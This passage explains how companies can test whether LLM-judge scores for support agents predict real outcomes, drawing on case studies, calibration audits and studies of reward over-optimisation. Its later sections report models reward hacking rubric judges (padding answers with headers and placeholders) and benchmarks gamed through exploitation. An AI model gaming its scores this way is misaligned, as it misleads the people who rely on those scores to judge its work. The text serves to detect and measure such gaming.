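A correlation measured on past replies is evidence only about condition 1, and only for the old policy. The company can check condition 2 as soon as it has scored the new policy's replies. To check condition 3, it needs outcomes under the new policy, and once it has those, it can compare them directly with the old policy's outcomes. Until then, it has to judge whether condition 3 is plausible.

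VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, discusses how the paradox can arise. As *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports, he proposed three questions for judging the danger. A company can ask them about a new support policy:

- Could the policy harm customers in some way that the score doesn't register? Unkept promises about refunds are one example.
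- Could something else explain why high scores go with good outcomes? Ticket difficulty often will.
- Could the policy raise scores for some customers while the score matters for others?

The last possibility is that approvals rise while outcomes get worse, which can happen without a hidden harm or a false correlation. Suppose a company handles 800 password resets and 200 refunds. It solves every reset whether or not a reviewer approves the reply. For refunds, approval reflects quality, so approved replies solve 90% of cases and rejected ones solve 40%. A new policy raises approvals on resets from 600 to 720 but lowers them on refunds from 120 to 80. Total approvals rise from 720 to 800, while solved tickets fall from 940 to 920. Reporting resets and refunds separately would show that approvals fell on refunds, the only tickets where approval predicts whether the case is solved.

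Showing that better scores cause better outcomes wouldn't be enough either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when the proxy is known to have a positive average effect on the outcome, as approval quality does in the example of resets and refunds. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for medical readers, therefore requires the treatment's effect on the proxy to capture its whole net effect on the outcome, in addition to a strong correlation.

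Training on a score makes this requirement harder to meet, because persuasive wording may account for more of a score of 0.9 after training than before. At the matchmaking platform, two rounds of prompt changes raised the AI agent's pacing score from 1.60 in the pilot to 2.70. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether sales also rose, because they haven't run a randomised test with payment as the outcome. One such test would answer this for a single policy change, and many would show how often higher scores come with better results.

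## Do better review scores predict better results in randomised tests?

A company that uses scores to choose between policies needs to know whether the policy with the higher score also produces the better outcome. Suppose the rental company compares a new policy with the current one in a randomised test on 2,000 refund cases. The test produces 2,000 scores and 2,000 outcomes, but only one pair of differences between the policies, one in the average score and one in the share of cases solved. To learn whether one difference predicts the other, the company needs such pairs from many tests.

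After five tests, each against the current policy, its records might look like this:

| Test | Change in review score (out of 100) | Change in share of cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +2.0 points |
| 2 | +2 | +0.5 points |
| 3 | +8 | −1.0 point |
| 4 | −3 | −1.5 points |
| 5 | +4 | +1.0 point |

The score correctly predicted the direction of the result in four of five tests, but coin flips would do at least as well 19% of the time. The one wrong prediction would also have been the most harmful, because a company relying on the scores would have launched the policy from test 3. Correct predictions in 15 of 20 tests would be much stronger evidence, since coin flips would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

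### T-Tech's referral agent

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* includes a test in which the policy with the higher score did worse. The team at T-Tech built an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays bonuses to customers who invite friends. The agent can look up rules and customer records but can't change anything, so it passes some cases to a human operator.

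Before learning from thousands of operators' replies, the team checked how much of their content the agent could have known. A language-model tool called Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked them against the rules and records available to the agent. It could fully verify only 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete.

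Most of the unverified claims were probably true. Manual review suggested that operators had made errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. The team had also tuned Walker to flag too many claims rather than too few. In a check of 100 examples, about a third of its flags were mistaken, and it missed a tenth of the claims that really were unsupported. At those rates, the true share of unsupported claims would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. Even so, an agent that copied the operators would learn to state bonus amounts and payment dates that it could not check.

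The team therefore built the reward from two measures. Precision (p) is how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. Coverage (c) is how much of the operator's reply the answer includes, counting only the claims that Walker verified. The core of the final reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

An answer with perfect precision and half coverage scores 0.65, while one with half precision and full coverage scores 0.50. The agent therefore gains more by avoiding unsupported claims than by repeating everything the operator said. The full formula also adds a bonus for looking up the relevant rules and deducts points for breaking them, missing the customer's point or being too long.

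Precision was essential. When the team rewarded only coverage, an LLM judge flagged 77% of the agent's text answers for hallucinations, compared with 8.6% under the final reward. Hallucinations here include unsupported or distorted claims and breaches of the response rules.

The team also trained a variant to answer more like the operators. It sorted conversations into 15 scenarios, each with a template for the expected steps, level of detail and tone. In this variant's reward, the team replaced coverage with a score based 70% on matching the template and 30% on addressing the customer's need.

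GPT-5.5 then compared the two agents' answers against the templates. Excluding ties, it chose the style variant 74.2% of the time (95% interval 69.9% to 78.5%). The team had calibrated this judge on 1,500 pairs of answers, where its choices agreed with the majority vote of three people at a kappa of 0.63.

In a nine-day randomised trial with 19,118 customers, the two agents ranked in the opposite order. The main outcome was automation, the share of conversations closed without a human operator. The trial also included the bank's old scripted bot, an agent running on GPT-5.5, and a smaller model trained to copy GPT-5.5's work.

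| Policy | Hallucinations (offline) | Customer's need addressed (offline) | Automation (live) | Operator time per customer (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | | | 63.3% | baseline |
| GPT-5.5 | 16–18% | 83–86% | 85.2% | −29.2% |
| Copy of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% |
| Style variant | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% |
| Final agent | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% |

(The ranges for GPT-5.5 cover two versions, with and without a step in which it criticises its own draft.)

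The final agent automated 5.8 points more conversations than the style variant. The margin of error is about 1.7 points if we treat each customer as one independent case, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

We can't tell whether the style itself was to blame, though, because the style variant hallucinated nearly three times as often and the two rewards also differed in how they treated precision and broken rules. A customer who receives the wrong bonus date may ask for an operator even if the reply follows the template closely. To isolate the effect of style, T-Tech would need to compare two agents that hallucinate equally often but write differently.

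The trial shows that a judge can agree fairly well with people and still pick the policy that automates less. The other offline scores didn't rank the four new policies in order of automation rate either. Five of the six possible pairs differ in automation rate by more than the margin of error. The policy that automated more had the lower hallucination rate in four of those five pairs, and the higher score for addressing the customer's need in three. The final agent scored worst of the four on addressing the customer's need, although its automation rate was within a point of the best. The five pairs come from only four policies, so they aren't five independent tests of the scores.

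T-Tech chose the final agent partly because it made fewer serious mistakes. Assessors who didn't know which model they were reading found critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations, compared with 2.8% for the style variant and 3.1% for the copy of GPT-5.5.

The company then tested the final agent against the scripted bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Automation was 80.8% with the agent and 63.3% with the bot, and the agent cut operator time per customer by 30%. It also cut repeat contact within 48 hours from 34.1% to 28.9%, so the extra automation didn't come from turning away customers who soon came back. Repeat contact within five days fell less, from 42.7% to 39.8%, which suggests that the agent postponed some returns instead of preventing them. Average satisfaction was 4.38 with the agent and 4.45 with the bot, a difference small enough to be chance.

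These results are strong evidence that the new system beat the old bot, but we can't tell how much the reward contributed, because T-Tech changed the model, the knowledge base and the tools at the same time.

### Agreement at Nubank

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, reports that its offline scores predict live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about cards lost or delayed in the post. Three analysts marked sample conversations as passing or failing on points such as whether the agent checked the delivery data and kept its replies short. The team tuned five LLM judges to match the analysts' majority verdicts. On conversations held back for testing, the four judges with published accuracy figures were right 73% to 89% of the time.

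The team then ran live tests on successive versions of the agent, V0 to V10. The main outcome was the transactional net promoter score, which comes from a survey straight after the conversation. It is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. For each version, the team plotted the change in the judges' average failure rate against the change in this score.

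V8 and V10 had the largest falls in failures, roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, and the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. Self-service, the share of customers who didn't need a person, also tended to rise as failures fell. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong.

The evidence comes from comparing ten new versions with a single baseline. The same team chose the judges' criteria, the customer measures and the versions to test. It also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers, so we don't know whether customers would have liked any of those. Nubank could find out by giving a few low-scoring versions a small share of traffic, but only if their low scores came from something harmless like wordiness.

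The ten versions also built on one another. V0 could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries, and some could order a replacement card without human help. Better tools would reduce the failures that the judges counted and also please customers, so we would expect both measures to improve as the agent matured. The judges can evidently tell a capable agent from a very basic one, but the chart gives us less reason to trust them to choose between two similar versions, which is harder.

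One comparison within the series comes closer to testing this. The team built versions on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The GPT-5 version had lower failure rates on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. A company that cared most about conciseness would have picked the GPT-4.1 version.

Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that a bigger improvement in review scores doesn't necessarily mean a bigger rise in satisfaction when agents do different kinds of work. For an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, two failure rates fell by about 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. The agents had different criteria and starting points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction can also rise at the expense of self-service.

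Nubank's second paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to play customers and make up the results of database lookups, to find a new agent's mistakes before it serves real customers. It reports a "high correlation" between simulation and production for the card-delivery agent. For each version of the agent, it compares the average failure rate in 250 simulated conversations with the average in 1,000 real ones. Both rates come from judges' scores, and the calculation includes no customer outcomes.

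The correlation of 0.74 is calculated from four versions. With so few, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. Five of the six pairs of versions rank in the same order in simulated and real conversations, but a random ordering would match at least five pairs one time in six. Two of the paper's co-authors also work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

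The paper reports two live tests of agents that had already been tested in simulation. The first involved a new card-management agent. In simulation, its fifth version transferred customers to a person unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for its first version. In the live test, the new agent's self-service rate was 4.9 points higher than that of an older card-delivery agent, and its satisfaction score was 36.7 points higher. The simulated and live comparisons therefore had different baselines, although the two baselines had a good deal in common because the new agent's first version inherited the older agent's prompts and tools.

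For the second test, the team wanted to replace the agent's commercial model with an open-weight one, meaning a model that anyone can download. It tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a version of Qwen3.5. The scores for this choice were mixed:

| Failure rate in simulation | Existing model | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right inputs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
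| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving status information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Simple average | 17.2% | 20.9% |

A company that went by the simple average would have kept the existing model. Alcobaça and colleagues instead treated the status failures as fixable, revised the prompt and ran the live test. Self-service rose by 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction. Simulation helped the team find a good candidate and a weakness to repair. We can't tell how well the scores ranked the candidates, because the team tested only one of the 29 on customers.

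### Meta's 489 comparisons

The audit by Li and colleagues at Meta is much larger, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments on an AI assistant. The team fitted a formula that converts its classifier's scores into predicted effects on engagement, then applied it unchanged to 90 comparisons from five new experiments and later to 113 from another eight.

A prediction counted as clear if its 95% interval excluded zero, and the same went for the live results. For the last 113 comparisons, the counts were:

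| | Frozen formula | Raw classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear predictions | 75 | 72 |
| Clear live results | 68 | 68 |
| Correct clear predictions | 58 | 24 |
| Clear predictions in the wrong direction | 0 | 31 |
| F1 | 81.1% | 34.3% |

Of the formula's 75 clear predictions, 58 came true (a precision of 77.3%), and those 58 were among 68 clear live results (a recall of 85.3%). F1 combines the two:

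F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. A formula that made only one clear prediction and got it right would have perfect precision, but its F1 would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 68), or 2.9%.

Most of the formula's advantage came from a term that records whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the model it would replace, which does not depend on the conversations. In the 35 comparisons between tiers, the formula had an F1 of 97.1%, against 3.0% for the raw score. All 31 of the raw score's wrong-direction predictions were in this group.

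In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the figures were 66.7% and 63.0%. Resampling whole experiments gave a range of 0 to 11 points for this gap, so the formula may not have helped at all. A support company that rewrites a prompt or retrains the same model is usually comparing policies within a tier, so it should expect something closer to 67% than 81%, if Meta's results carry over to support at all.

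Meta's classifier also learned from users' behaviour rather than reviewers' judgments, but the audit includes some scores that are closer to reviewers' scores. Li and colleagues compared their method with five other evaluators used at Meta, some model-based judges and some rule-based checks, on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. The best of the five had an F1 of 46.7%, compared with 55.0% for the raw classifier score and 72.4% for the version with the formula. The best evaluator's data was approximate because the team had to read it from screenshots.

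That is a poor result for the judges, though it may be partly because the live outcome was engagement over seven days. A judge could correctly identify the more accurate answer and still fail to predict whether the user returns.

The 113 comparisons also contain less information than 113 separate tests would. Five experiments supplied 110 of them, and comparisons within an experiment can share a control group. When the team gave each of the eight experiments equal weight, the formula's F1 fell to 63.0%, while the raw score's was 16.0%. The team also chose its analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were known. A new set of experiments with the analysis fixed in advance would be more convincing.

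### How noise hides agreement

Review scores can also look like worse predictors than they are because the live tests are too small. A test measures a policy's true effect plus noise from how customers happened to be split between the groups.

Suppose the true effects of the rental company's policies on repeat contact have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1.5 percentage points. With about 1,050 guests in each group and a repeat contact rate of 30%, noise adds a standard deviation of about 2 points. Variances are squares of standard deviations, and independent ones add up:

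1.5² + 2² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25.

Real differences between policies therefore make up 2.25/6.25, or 36%, of the variance in the measured effects. The correlation that the company sees across its tests is

measured r = true r × √(real share in outcomes × real share in scores).

If the company measures the change in scores exactly, and real differences make up 36% of the variance in measured outcomes, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √0.36 = 0.48. Because the noise is unrelated to the scores, it spreads the measured outcomes more widely without changing their covariance with the scores, so the correlation shrinks in proportion to the added spread. With four times as many guests in each test, real differences would make up 69% of the variance and the measured correlation would be 0.67.

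Counting how often the score correctly predicts the direction of change has the same weakness. If a policy truly reduces repeat contact by 1 point, a test with this much noise will show an increase 31% of the time. Even a score that always predicted the true direction would appear wrong in those tests.

The company can estimate how much of the variance is real because each test has a standard error, which measures its noise. It subtracts the average squared standard error (4) from the variance of the measured effects (6.25), which leaves 2.25, or 36% of the total. It can then divide the measured correlation of 0.48 by √0.36 to recover the true correlation of 0.8.

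The correction is less helpful than it looks when there are few tests. With 20 tests, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.05 to 0.76. Dividing both ends by 0.6 gives a range from about 0.08 to well above 1, the highest possible correlation. The score could predict test results almost perfectly or hardly at all, and the company would need more tests, or larger ones, to find out which.

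Noise doesn't explain the clearest failures above. At T-Tech, the gap in automation was more than three times its margin of error. At Meta, the live tests showed a clear effect in all 31 cases where the raw score predicted the wrong direction.

### Scoring the conversations in the test

A company that already runs randomised tests can add to its evidence with little extra work. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running the LLM judge on data from the test itself, then checking whether the version it scored higher also did better with users. If the judge's scores rose but user outcomes didn't, the judge is measuring something that doesn't drive those outcomes, and the team adjusts it. Each finished test adds one more comparison between a change in judge scores and a change in user outcomes.

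The post gives the example of a team whose judge flags recommendations likely to damage a user's trust. After the team fixes the problem, the judge can confirm that there are fewer of them, but the team needs an experiment to find out whether users who received the improved version stayed more engaged.

Spotify uses offline scores to decide which ideas to test live, then relies on the live test for the final decision. It ships a positive result from only about 12% of its A/B tests. Its teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary measures such as crash rates, session length and retention, and according to the post, no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. Spotify doesn't report how often the judges' preferences matched the test results, so although its practice is a sensible way to collect evidence, it doesn't yet show that the scores are valid.

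If the rental company adopted this method, a judge would score the chats from both groups after each test. The judge should see each chat only up to the reply, because a guest's reaction reveals part of the outcome.

A second difficulty is that noise can make the two measures seem to agree more than they do, because chance differences between the test groups can move both. The same problem arises with early and late effects. For example, if the guests assigned to the new policy happen to be more patient, they write clearer messages, which makes good replies easier, and they are less likely to write again.

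The company can avoid this by randomly splitting the guests in each group into two halves, scoring the chats of one half and measuring repeat contact in the other. Chance differences in the first half are then unrelated to those in the second, so a correlation across tests has to come from the policies. Each measurement uses half as many guests, however, which makes it noisier. Since the judge is cheap to run and outcomes are noisier than its scores, the company might score the chats of a quarter of the guests and measure repeat contact in the rest.

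### Choosing a proxy from past tests

Once a company has finished many tests, it can use them to choose which early measure to rely on in the next one. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. A surrogate index uses data on individual customers to estimate how early measures relate to late outcomes. The paper's approach uses the results of whole tests instead, so it measures directly whether policies that improved the proxy also improved the outcome.

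A proxy's usefulness depends on its noise as well as its true correlation with the outcome, so the proxy with the highest true correlation isn't always the best. Suppose the rental company cares about rebooking within a year and has two candidate proxies. The checklist score varies little from chat to chat, so even a small test measures it precisely, but across past tests it is only moderately related to rebooking. The share of cases solved within seven days is closely related to rebooking but much noisier. For each candidate, the company multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the share of variance that is real rather than noise. The result is the correlation between the change it will measure in the proxy and the true change in rebooking.

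| | Checklist score | Solved within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with rebooking, across tests | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Real share of variance in a small test | 95% | 25% |
| Correlation the company can use in a small test | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, with ten times as many guests | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The company should go by the checklist in the small test, and by cases solved in a test with ten times as many guests. It could also combine the two, giving more weight to cases solved as the test gets larger.

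To fill in the first row, the company has to remove the noise from its past results, as in the calculation that turned 0.48 back into 0.8. If it picked the proxy with the highest measured correlation, it would favour one that happened to be precise in past tests. It would also favour any proxy that shares noise with the outcome, unless it had measured the two on different guests.

Trying many candidate proxies also risks finding one that correlates only by chance. If the company tries ten worthless proxies, unrelated to one another, on 20 past tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant correlation. It should choose the proxy using older tests, write down the choice and check it on newer ones, as Meta did when it froze its formula.

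The past tests also have to resemble the next one. Meta's raw classifier score predicted well on 75 early comparisons between models of different tiers, with an F1 of 82.6%. In the next batch of experiments, all 22 of its clear predictions about such comparisons were in the wrong direction.

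## How can scores be calibrated to outcomes, and how does one notice when the calibration fails?

A company can turn review scores into success rates by calibrating them, which means fitting a map from each score to the average outcome at that score. Without calibration, a score of 85 out of 100 doesn't mean that 85% of such replies solve the guest's problem. The company fits the map to past replies, so it also has to check that the map still holds for each new policy.

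Causal Judge Evaluation, the method that Landesberg and Narayan propose, does both. The rental company would take five steps:

1. An LLM judge cheaply scores every reply.
2. Staff obtain the costly label for a small random sample, for example by checking the payment ledger and later messages to see whether each refund problem was solved.
3. An analyst fits a rising curve from scores to labels.
4. The analyst uses the curve to estimate the policy's success rate, with an interval that allows for errors in the curve.
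5. Staff label a small random sample of each new policy's replies, and the analyst tests whether the curve's predictions are right on average.

### Fitting the curve

Suppose the company has labels for 500 replies, 100 in each of five score bands.

| Judge's score | Solved | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 40% | 40% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 70–79 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 80–89 | 70% | 70% |
| 90–100 | 80% | 80% |

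The dip from 55% to 50% is small enough to be chance. Isotonic regression removes it by finding the curve f that comes closest to the labels Y without ever falling as the score S rises:

minimise Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))², with f(s) ≤ f(s′) whenever s < s′.

When neighbouring bands are out of order, the method pools them and assigns the joint average to both. The curve can otherwise take any shape. Its average prediction for the labelled replies always equals their average outcome, which is 59% here.

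LLM judges often favour long replies regardless of quality. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend first predicting the label from both score and length, then fitting the rising curve to that prediction. In their benchmark, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%.

The labelled sample has to be random. In a separate test on people's preferences between answers, the true rate of positive labels was about 51%. The estimates were 14 points too low when 30% of the labels used to fit the curve were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. A company that mostly labels complaints would underestimate its success rate in the same way, unless it weights each case to correct for its chance of selection.

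### An interval that includes the curve's errors

Suppose the judge gives 5,000 replies an average score of 88 out of 100, but only 80% of them solve the problem. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the usual 95% confidence interval for their average is about 87.6 to 88.4. Scoring more replies would narrow this interval but wouldn't correct the judge's overestimate.

The calibrated estimate has two parts:

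V = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ)).

The first part averages the curve's predictions over all n scored replies. The second averages the residuals (actual minus predicted outcomes) over the m labelled replies. For each labelled reply, f₋ⱼ is a curve fitted without that reply's group of cases, because a curve fitted to a case tends to predict it too well. If the predictions average 61% and the residuals average −1 point, the estimate is 60%.

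A different sample of labels would have produced a different curve. To allow for this, the analyst uses the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, then refitting the curve and recalculating the estimate. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. In the benchmark, intervals that treated the curve as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample, compared with about 95% for bootstrap intervals.

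### What the benchmark shows

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a base model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, a larger model, and a policy instructed to confuse and mislead users. The method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly with labels for 5% of cases, and averaged 94% across all the sample sizes and labelling rates they tried.

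Raw scores ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly on average, so calibration improved the rankings only modestly. It improved estimates of each policy's quality much more, reducing the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. The 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

The curve's predictions were also accurate on average for three of the four policies it wasn't fitted to. For the fourth, the misleading policy, the mean residual was −0.31, so the curve overstated its quality by 31 points on average, and the test rejected the calibration.

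However, the costly label came from GPT-5, which rated the answers under the same instructions as the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano. The benchmark shows that a small sample of labels can convert a cheap model's scores into an expensive model's scores. It does not show that either model's scores track business outcomes, because nobody recorded whether any of the answers solved a problem.

The reported saving is also a little overstated because it leaves out the cost of the audits. Labelling everything would have cost $55, against $4.05 for the calibrated method. Auditing 200 answers from each of the other four policies would add about $1.76 at the same prices, which cuts the saving from 14-fold to about 9-fold.

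A second experiment used unit test results as labels, which don't depend on a model's judgment. GPT-4o mini predicted whether programs would pass their tests. For the two policies that passed the audit, calibration with 97 labels reduced the error by 32%. But their programs passed the tests 87.2% and 87.4% of the time, almost exactly the base policy's 87.4%, so assuming no change from the base policy would have worked just as well.

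The two policies that really were worse both failed the audit:

| Policy | Programs that passed | Mean residual | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, judged by itself | 80.9% | −0.065 | about 87% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | 84% |

The calibrated scores missed almost all of the decline in both cases, which is fairly strong evidence for doing the audit rather than relying on the curve alone.

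### Auditing a new policy

Suppose every reply from the rental company's new policy scores above 90, so the curve predicts 80% success. Staff trace 200 randomly chosen cases and find that 124 were solved, or 62%. A solved case has a residual of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and an unsolved one has a residual of −0.80. The mean residual is

(124 × 0.20 − 76 × 0.80) / 200 = −0.18.

Its standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to −0.11. Zero is well outside that range, so the company should reject the calibration. The 80% came from only 100 labelled replies, and accounting for that sampling error widens the interval to about −0.28 to −0.08, which still excludes zero.

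Adding the residual to the prediction gives 80% − 18 points, which is the 62% the company already found in the audit. The curve makes the same prediction for every reply, so the scores no longer add any information. If all the replies fall in one score band, a new curve won't help much either, and the company may need a judge that can distinguish between them.

Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. If 154 of the 200 cases had been solved, the residual would have been −0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.03. The policy would pass, although its success rate might be 9 points lower than predicted. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. At a predicted rate of 80%, an audit of 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point shortfall, and an audit of 200 has the same chance of detecting an 8-point shortfall. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shortfall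 requires about 1,400 labels. The company should therefore decide how large a shortfall would matter before it chooses the sample size.

Errors can also cancel out. If 80% of cases are password resets that do 5 points better than predicted, and 20% are refunds that do 20 points worse, the mean residual is zero. The company should look at the residuals separately for each case type and score range, though each group will need enough labels of its own.

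*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal-reasoning models, proposes a different warning sign, a drop in the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. This can show that a score has stopped ranking outputs properly. But if every reply became 18 percentage points less likely to succeed, the ranking and the correlation would barely change, so a company that reports success rates still needs the residual.

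### Why optimisation breaks the curve

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | Random errors by the judge lift some ordinary replies to the top |
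| Extremal | Optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the score | The new policy promises instant refunds, which the old one almost never did |
| Causal | Something else drives both score and outcome, so raising the score doesn't help | Easy tickets get more approvals and more solutions |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A vendor paid by score tunes its agent to the judge's tastes |

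Calibration can deal with regressional errors. If the score is true quality X plus independent noise Z that averages zero, and both follow bell curves, the expected quality at a given score is

average + (score − average) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise vary equally, a reply that scores 10 points above the mean is on average only 5 points better. A curve fitted to real outcomes already includes this shrinkage. Quality still rises with the score in this model, so regressional error can't explain why training sometimes makes outcomes worse.

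Extremal errors can. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible replies:

| Reply | How often the old policy writes it | Score | Chance that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 90% |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 60% |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 40% |

Under the old policy, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88. C scores higher than A but does worse, so a curve that can't fall as the score rises has to predict 88% for both. That prediction is right on average for the old policy, and a sample of 200 replies would contain only about four Cs. If training then pushes the policy towards the highest score, it will write C every time. The curve will still predict 88%, but the true rate of acceptable replies will have fallen from 74% to 40%.

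*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that optimising for a score keeps helping when extreme quality is more common than extreme errors in the score. When extreme errors are more common, they make up a growing share of the top scores, and selecting harder can become useless or harmful. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on how accurate the reward is among the best replies, rather than overall. A company that sends the highest-scoring of 16 drafts should therefore collect extra labels for high-scoring drafts and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

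### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Because human labels were too expensive, a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. The team trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score. When they picked the best of n replies, the gain in gold score followed

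R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected replies are from what the original policy would write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond that point, choosing from more replies gives worse results even though the small model's scores keep rising.

Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

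On the medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, it had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had risen to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

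A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The stronger judge is still a language model, so the study doesn't prove that doctors would have preferred the answers from step 240. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always worked, slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points.

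Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of these criteria, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

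Even after the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The rubric may be the cause, as with T-Tech's points for greetings, because it rewarded completeness and included too little about errors.

More preference data lets a company optimise harder, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

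√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the company allows. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. Those 500-fold extra comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40%. Plain log M fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gains flatten out under either.

The formula suggests letting K grow in step with log M. For a company that picks the best of n replies, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from about ten times as many replies. The theory assumes that labels reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover a bias that reviewers share, such as their liking for three-day refund promises.

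*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews evidence that scores can be exploited through training, selection among outputs and prompt changes. A company that only rewrites its prompts therefore still has to audit the result. The paper cites a set of 47 contract-analysis cases on which the pass rate reached 100% through exploitation, compared with a clean baseline of 68.1%.

### How often to re-audit

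The company should audit every new policy, even one that differs only in its prompt or tools, before relying on the curve's prediction. It should also re-audit when something outside the policy changes, such as the payment system or the mix of guests. If the judge changes, the company can rescore the cases it has already labelled and refit the curve, since their outcomes are still valid.

Long training runs need checks along the way. Yang and colleagues' medical model had passed its best point by step 240 of 600. A single check at the end would have shown that it beat the starting model, but not that an earlier version was better.

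A policy that stays in place needs a smaller but steady sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows, for rankings of models, that an accurate judge can reduce the number of human labels, but only a perfect one would let the rate of human sampling shrink to zero.

Suppose the rental company labels 50 random cases a week. If it tests the residual every week at the usual 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. Acting only when the residual is at least three standard errors from zero reduces that chance to about 13%. Under this rule, the company would catch the 18-point shortfall slightly more than half the time using the first week's labels, and about nine times in ten using two weeks of labels pooled together.

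### Dividing a labelling budget

To estimate one policy's success rate within a fixed budget, the company has to choose how many replies to score (n) and how many to label (m). Landesberg and Narayan derive a square-root rule:

m/n = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(variance due to labelling / variance due to scoring).

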